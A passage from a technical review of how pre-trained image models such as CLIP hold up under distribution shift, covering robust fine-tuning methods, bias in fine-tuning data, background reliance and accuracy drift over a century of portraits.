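Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a model is right on 70% of images and a person on 60%. By chance they would agree on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. If they actually agree on 68%, κ is 0.14/0.46, or about 0.30. A value of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same images. The measured values were at most about 0.45, similar to those of older models in earlier studies.

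### How new the distortions are

Li and colleagues support their claim of novelty partly with the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of the average difference between two image collections, computed here from CLIP features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. But Mintun and colleagues found that average distance is a poor predictor of the effect of training, because a few similar training images can be enough to help. The web contains photo mosaics, collages and glitch art, so LAION may contain images similar to those in LAION-C despite the large average distance. Li and colleagues also cite the greater difficulty of LAION-C, but this is weak evidence too, since a distortion can be hard simply because it hides most of the object.

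The training method may also have prepared some models for particular distortions. Li and colleagues suggest that learning to reconstruct hidden patches helps models recognize covered objects, which would explain EVA's scores on shapes and stickers. The evidence is mixed, because BEiT-v2, which was also trained on hidden patches, reached 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on geometric shapes, where guessing would score about 6%.

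### Why the results can both be true

LAION-C seems to support a more favourable view of web-trained models than the two retraining studies do, but the studies compare different things. Li and colleagues compared models with people on images that were hard for both. Before they fine-tuned it, their large CLIP transformer classified 99.8% of the undistorted images correctly but only about 57% of the distorted ones, which was still slightly better than the best people. The retraining studies had no human participants and compared versions of CLIP trained with and without a certain kind of image.

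Model size also matters. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a small transformer with 32-pixel patches. A CLIP model of that size and patch width, pre-trained on LAION and fine-tuned on ImageNet, scored only 36.4% on LAION-C, well below the average person. A transformer of similar size with smaller patches, trained on labelled images instead of web captions, scored 47.1%. The models that match or exceed the best people are much larger.

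The tasks also differ in what remains of the original photograph. Stickers and shapes leave some patches of real fur or metal, and the luminance checkerboard preserves most outlines, so features learned from photographs still apply. A doodle of a lion has no fur, no background and few of the original outlines. To find out whether a model's score on LAION-C reflects a general ability or training on similar web images, researchers would have to remove mosaics, collages and glitch art from a training set, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with renditions, then retrain the model and test it on LAION-C.

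## Fine-tuning, dataset bias and shifts met in deployment

Developers with labelled images for a task usually fine-tune a pre-trained model on them to raise accuracy on that task, but this can also undo part of the robustness the model gained in pre-training. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, measured both effects by fine-tuning a large CLIP transformer on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last row shows their remedy, which averages the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models.

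| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Only a linear classifier trained | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Averaged weights | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

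Fine-tuning the whole network raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet and 6.3 on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet. Accuracy fell on the other four test sets, including by 12.3 points on ImageNet-A. Such losses are hard to predict from ImageNet accuracy. With a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates produced ImageNet accuracies 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points.

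### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains the loss of out-of-distribution accuracy with a two-layer linear model, f(x) = v·Bx. The matrix B computes the pre-trained features, and the vector v, called the head, turns them into a prediction. A new task needs a new head, which usually starts with random or zero weights. Fine-tuning then adjusts v and B together, but changes B only in directions that occur in the training images.

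Suppose, for example, that the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pre-training has learned a perfect feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always zero. A linear probe keeps the feature fixed and learns only its weight, v = 2, which gives the correct output for every input. Fine-tuning from v = 0 in very small steps increases v and b₁ together until their product reaches 2, at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. Since b₂ is still 1, the model now predicts 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. It fits the fine-tuning data exactly but is wrong whenever x₂ is not zero.

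The remedy is to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, v is already 2 when fine-tuning starts, so there is no error to correct and the feature does not change. Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten distribution shifts, using networks pre-trained with CLIP or a later version of MoCo. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy in-distribution and 59% out-of-distribution, while a linear probe averaged 83% and 66%. Probing first and then fine-tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 percentage point in-distribution and 10 points out-of-distribution, and changed the features 10 to 100 times less. Ordinary fine-tuning did better than a linear probe on shifted data when the shift was small or the pre-trained features were poor.

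A badly initialised head can't be the only cause. Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, already a good head, and the model still lost 4.8 points on average under shift after fine-tuning. A linear classifier trained on frozen features, which this training cannot distort, lost 3.7 points on renditions. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared images with many and few spurious cues, and also found that CLIP's effective robustness fell significantly after a linear head was trained on ImageNet. Some of the loss must therefore come from what the new classifier learns from ImageNet.

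### Averaging the weights

Write θ₀ for the parameters of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned one. The method of Wortsman and colleagues, called WiSE-FT, uses

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

with α between 0 and 1. If a weight is 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after it, α = 0.5 gives 0.4. The result is one ordinary network that costs no more to run than either original. Averaging two networks trained from different random starting points usually gives a network no better than chance. It works here because fine-tuning started from θ₀, and accuracy stays high all along the line between the two sets of parameters.

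When only the linear classifier is fine-tuned, averaging the weights of the fine-tuned and zero-shot models is the same as averaging their outputs. Wortsman and colleagues used this simpler case to study why the method helps. The two models make different mistakes, and the fine-tuned model tends to be more accurate and more confident on ImageNet, while the zero-shot model tends to be so on shifted images. When they disagree, the more confident model usually determines the average. This explanation is less certain when the whole network is fine-tuned, because averaging weights is then not equivalent to averaging outputs.

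### Newer methods of robust fine-tuning

Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, restrain the model during fine-tuning instead of correcting it afterwards. They use distillation, where the student is the network being fine-tuned and the teacher is an average of its past weights. Earlier methods mostly used an exponential average, in which old weights fade quickly. If each update keeps 99% of the previous average, the starting weights make up less than 1% of the teacher after 500 updates. The teacher is then almost identical to the student and no longer restrains it.

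TRACER updates the teacher by

$$\text{teacher}_t = (1-\omega_t)\,\text{teacher}_{t-1} + \omega_t\,\text{student}_t, \qquad \omega_t = \frac{\kappa(\tau_t)}{\sum_{j \le t}\kappa(\tau_j)}$$

where τ is the fraction of training completed and κ is proportional to 1/√(τ(1 − τ)). This function is large at the beginning and end of training. A student state from 1% of the way through gets about five times the weight of one from the middle, so the pre-trained model keeps a real influence.

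Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, control which features may change. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Morelli and colleagues trained one on the original CLIP model and then froze it. During fine-tuning they add the penalty

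$$\lambda_1\,\|\Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k\ \text{inactive before}} |s_k|$$

Here Δr is the change in an image's representation, Δs is the change in the strengths s of its p dictionary features, and W_d is the matrix that converts features back into a representation. The first term penalises changes that the dictionary cannot express, and the second penalises features that were inactive in the original model. Fine-tuning can still strengthen or weaken active features. In one example, CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner, and fine-tuning corrected this by strengthening the "pirate ship" feature and weakening the "schooner" one.

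Both studies fine-tuned the same medium-sized CLIP transformer on ImageNet. The table gives ImageNet accuracy, followed by average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. CaRot is an earlier distillation method that uses an exponential average as the teacher.

| Method | TRACER study (%) | Autoencoder study (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 / 59.5 | 68.3 / 59.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.8 / 57.1 | 81.3 / 59.1 |
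| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 82.1 / 59.4 | |
| Averaged weights (WiSE-FT) | | 81.7 / 64.4 |
| Penalty on any change in representation | | 82.8 / 64.5 |
| CaRot | 83.2 / 64.0 | 83.1 / 63.7 |
| TRACER | 82.8 / 65.5 | |
| Sparse autoencoder | | 82.9 / 64.6 |

TRACER has the best score under shift, but it is only about a point above weight averaging, a much simpler method from 2021, and the two scores come from different studies. On a CLIP ResNet-50, TRACER and CaRot had practically the same average over five shifts (42.73% and 42.71%). The theory behind TRACER also does not explain why it does better than ordinary fine-tuning. The theory treats the image encoder as a single linear layer, and in that setting TRACER and ordinary fine-tuning reach the same solution, which fits the task in directions that the training images cover and keeps the pre-trained weights in all others.

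The sparse autoencoder scored only 0.1 points more than a plain penalty on changes in the representation. Morelli and colleagues call the gain marginal and recommend the method mainly because it makes fine-tuning easier to inspect. The choice of what to penalise seems to matter more, as Asadollahzadeh and colleagues penalised changes in the weights instead and reached only 57.3% under shift.

### Pre-training does not remove bias from the fine-tuning data

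Even if fine-tuning preserves the pre-trained features, the new training data may teach the model a shortcut. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes two ways a model can fail under shift. It can fail to extrapolate to something absent from the fine-tuning data, such as photographs taken at night. It can also rely on a bias in that data, for example if 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. A shift that reverses this pattern requires no extrapolation, since the training data already include some outdoor cats and indoor dogs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pre-training helps with extrapolation but not with bias.

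They prove this for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. If training starts from weights w₀, it ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^{*} + \text{proj}_{\perp}\,w_0$$

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data, and the second term is the part of w₀ perpendicular to all the training examples. Pre-training can affect the result only through this second term.

An invented example with cats and dogs illustrates the theorem. The animal's shape and the setting are features with values −1 (cat-like, indoors) and +1 (dog-like, outdoors), and a positive score means "dog". A third feature, darkness, is 0 by day and 1 at night. If shape indicates the right animal 75% of the time and setting 90%, and their errors are independent, training gives them weights of 1.10 and 2.20 from any starting point. All the training photographs are from daytime, so the weight for darkness never changes.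 Suppose that weight is 4 in a random start and 0 after pre-training.

| Photograph of a cat | Score, random start | Score, pre-trained start |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors by day | −3.30 (cat) | −3.30 (cat) |
| Indoors at night | 0.70 (dog) | −3.30 (cat) |
| Outdoors by day | 1.10 (dog) | 1.10 (dog) |

Pre-training corrects the error at night but cannot correct the outdoor one, because the biased data determine the weight for the setting.

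Cohen-Wang and colleagues found similar behaviour in deep networks when they altered ImageNet in four ways. Pre-trained transformers had substantial effective robustness when the test images had tints absent from training or were upside down. They had almost none when a colour tint predicted the class only in training or when the classes changed in how common they were, two shifts that introduce no new kind of image.

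Natural shifts mix the two kinds of failure. Across 55 pre-trained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 1.80 points, even though the largest model had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on two billion captioned images. Some of these models did much better on sketches. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then trained a classifier to pick out the sketches and renditions that could have come from ImageNet. Pre-training helped much less on those than on the rest, as expected from their argument.

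Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy for bias on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which 24% of the women but 2% of the men are blond. A model trained to recognise blond hair can therefore use gender as a shortcut. They took photographs of women and edited a copy of each to have the opposite hair colour, so that only hair colour predicted the label. Fine-tuning CLIP on 64 of these images gave a more robust model than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA, and the model remained accurate even though the set contained no men. Networks trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust, but needed many more of them to reach similar accuracy.

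The rule has exceptions. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found that pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet reduced reliance on harmful spurious features, although some classes, including "flagpole" and "bookshop", remained strongly affected. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an explanation Tu and colleagues proposed for language tasks, that a pre-trained model may generalise better from the few training examples that contradict the bias.

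### Backgrounds in CLIP's own training data

Web images have biases too, so a CLIP model can rely on spurious features without any fine-tuning. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set called CounterAnimal to measure this. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and found the backgrounds on which a small CLIP model recognised each animal best and worst. They kept 45 kinds of animal for which the difference in accuracy exceeded 5%. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

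Other CLIP models also lost accuracy. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-bigG are transformers of increasing size.

| Model | Training pairs | Easy backgrounds (%) | Hard backgrounds (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN, 2 billion | 90.8 | 80.6 | 10.2 |
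| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |

Larger models and models trained on more carefully filtered data had smaller drops, while training on five times as much LAION data made hardly any difference. Models trained on ImageNet were more robust on this test than CLIP. But Wang and colleagues chose the photographs using a CLIP model's failures, much as ImageNet-A was selected using ResNet-50's, so the result doesn't show that ImageNet models rely less on backgrounds in general.

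Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, dispute that backgrounds cause most of the drop. They divided each image into regions, hid one region at a time from CLIP and measured how much the match with the predicted label weakened. They counted an error as background-driven if the important regions lay mainly outside the animal. Only 6.2% of errors on the easy photographs and 7.3% on the hard ones met this test. In most of the others, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

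This probably underestimates the role of backgrounds. The model may need a familiar background to tell two similar species apart, and an error it makes without that background would still count as animal-driven. Agarwal and colleagues' own test set, COVAR, suggests a larger effect. They used an image generator to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different settings, and CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, with almost no change for some classes and drops of more than 50 points for others. Flaws in the generated images may account for part of this.

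Two other experiments separate the background from the object more directly. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports CLIP's results on images of the same birds against different backgrounds. CLIP classified waterbirds correctly in 88.3% of images with water and 70.1% of those with land. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animals in CounterAnimal from their backgrounds before classifying them. For two of the stronger CLIP models, the gaps between the easy and hard photographs, about 10 and 6 points, hardly changed. So CLIP does rely on backgrounds, but CounterAnimal's figures also include differences in how the animals look.

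### New hospitals, cameras and regions

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts that arise in practical use. It includes the tumour slides from different hospitals, the camera-trap photographs and the satellite images that Miller and colleagues used. These tasks are far from everyday web photographs, and CLIP does poorly on two of them without fine-tuning. Morelli and colleagues obtained these results with the medium-sized CLIP transformer:

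| Method | Camera traps, ordinary test | Camera traps, shifted test | Satellite, ordinary test | Satellite, later years, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| Averaged weights, α = 0.5 | 38.6 | 30.8 | 61.5 | 40.3 |
| Averaged weights, best α | 44.8 | 33.1 | 69.2 | 42.1 |
| Penalty on any change in representation | 48.1 | 34.7 | 69.2 | 42.8 |
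| Sparse autoencoder | 49.6 | 38.1 | 69.2 | 42.8 |

The satellite columns show accuracy in per cent, and the camera-trap columns show the F1 score, which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms. The F1 score is averaged over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

Staying close to the pre-trained model helped preserve robustness on ImageNet, but on camera traps, averaging the weights lowered the score even on the shifted test, presumably because the zero-shot model had little useful knowledge to restore. Wortsman and colleagues had reported that averaging with α = 0.5 gained 6.2 points on camera traps and 3.5 on satellite images, mainly with a larger CLIP model, so the method's value on such tasks seems to depend on the model or the training settings. The sparse autoencoder's 2.5-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning on camera traps is also uncertain, since its score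 had a standard deviation of 1.6 across three runs.

In the satellite task, a model must extrapolate from training images taken from 2002 to 2012 to test images from 2016 and 2017. It must also avoid bias, because some regions have few training images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined a pre-trained CLIP ResNet-50 with a debiasing method that retrains the final layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Each method alone made the model more robust, and the combination did better than either. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images, which supports the view that they address different failures.

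Developers can also use knowledge of the shift to choose augmentations. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) proposes altering the features that vary misleadingly from place to place while preserving those that remain informative. On tumour slides, for instance, a developer could vary the stain colour, which depends on the laboratory, without changing the shapes of cells. Camera traps are harder because the background identifies a particular camera but also shows the habitat, which helps to predict the species, so removing the background entirely would discard useful information. The approach deliberately applies what Mintun and colleagues observed with corruptions, which is that augmentation helps most when it resembles the shift.

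Many practical tasks have few labelled images, and some pre-trained networks have no zero-shot classifier to average with. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) tested models with small training sets. It adapted weight averaging to networks pre-trained on ImageNet by replacing the zero-shot model with a linear-probe model.

### A century of portraits

Time causes a shift even if the camera and the task stay the same. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, studied this with 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors, taken between 1905 and 2013. The models had to classify each person as male or female, and hairstyles, clothing and image quality changed over the decades. Holzinger and Colletti trained each model on all the portraits up to a certain period and tested it on every period. If $M_{ij}$ is the accuracy in period j after training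 up to period i, then

$$\text{decay} = \text{mean}_i\,M_{ii} - \text{mean}_{j>i}\,M_{ij}$$

is the accuracy lost, on average, when a model moves from the last period it trained on to later ones.

A medium-sized convolutional network was among the most accurate at first, at 92.8%, but its accuracy fell 13.9 points to about 79%. A small fully connected network, which has no built-in assumptions about image layout, started at 69.3% and lost only 7.1 points. Nine frozen pre-trained encoders, each paired with a trained linear classifier, lost 7.9 to 10.4 points. A small DINOv3 model was the most stable of the nine. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that best separate the classes in one period are often the first to become outdated.

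A model that loses less accuracy over time can still be the worse choice. The fully connected network lost fewer points than the convolutional one, but it was still about 17 points less accurate, on average, on later portraits. The convolutional network's lead disappeared only over the longest gaps in time. Guessing would score about 50%, so a weaker model has less accuracy to lose. As a share of its margin over guessing, the convolutional network lost less, about 32% compared with about 37% for the fully connected network. The models also differed in size, and the smallest version of a design often lost less accuracy than its larger versions, so the differences may not come from architecture alone.

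The frozen encoders have a further advantage that the experiment doesn't control for. Their developers trained them on modern image collections, which show people with the hairstyles and clothes of later decades. A portrait from 1990 may therefore resemble images in the encoder's pre-training data, even if the linear classifier was trained only on portraits from before 1950. Developers who deploy such a model today can't rely on this advantage, because its pre-training data contain no images from the future.
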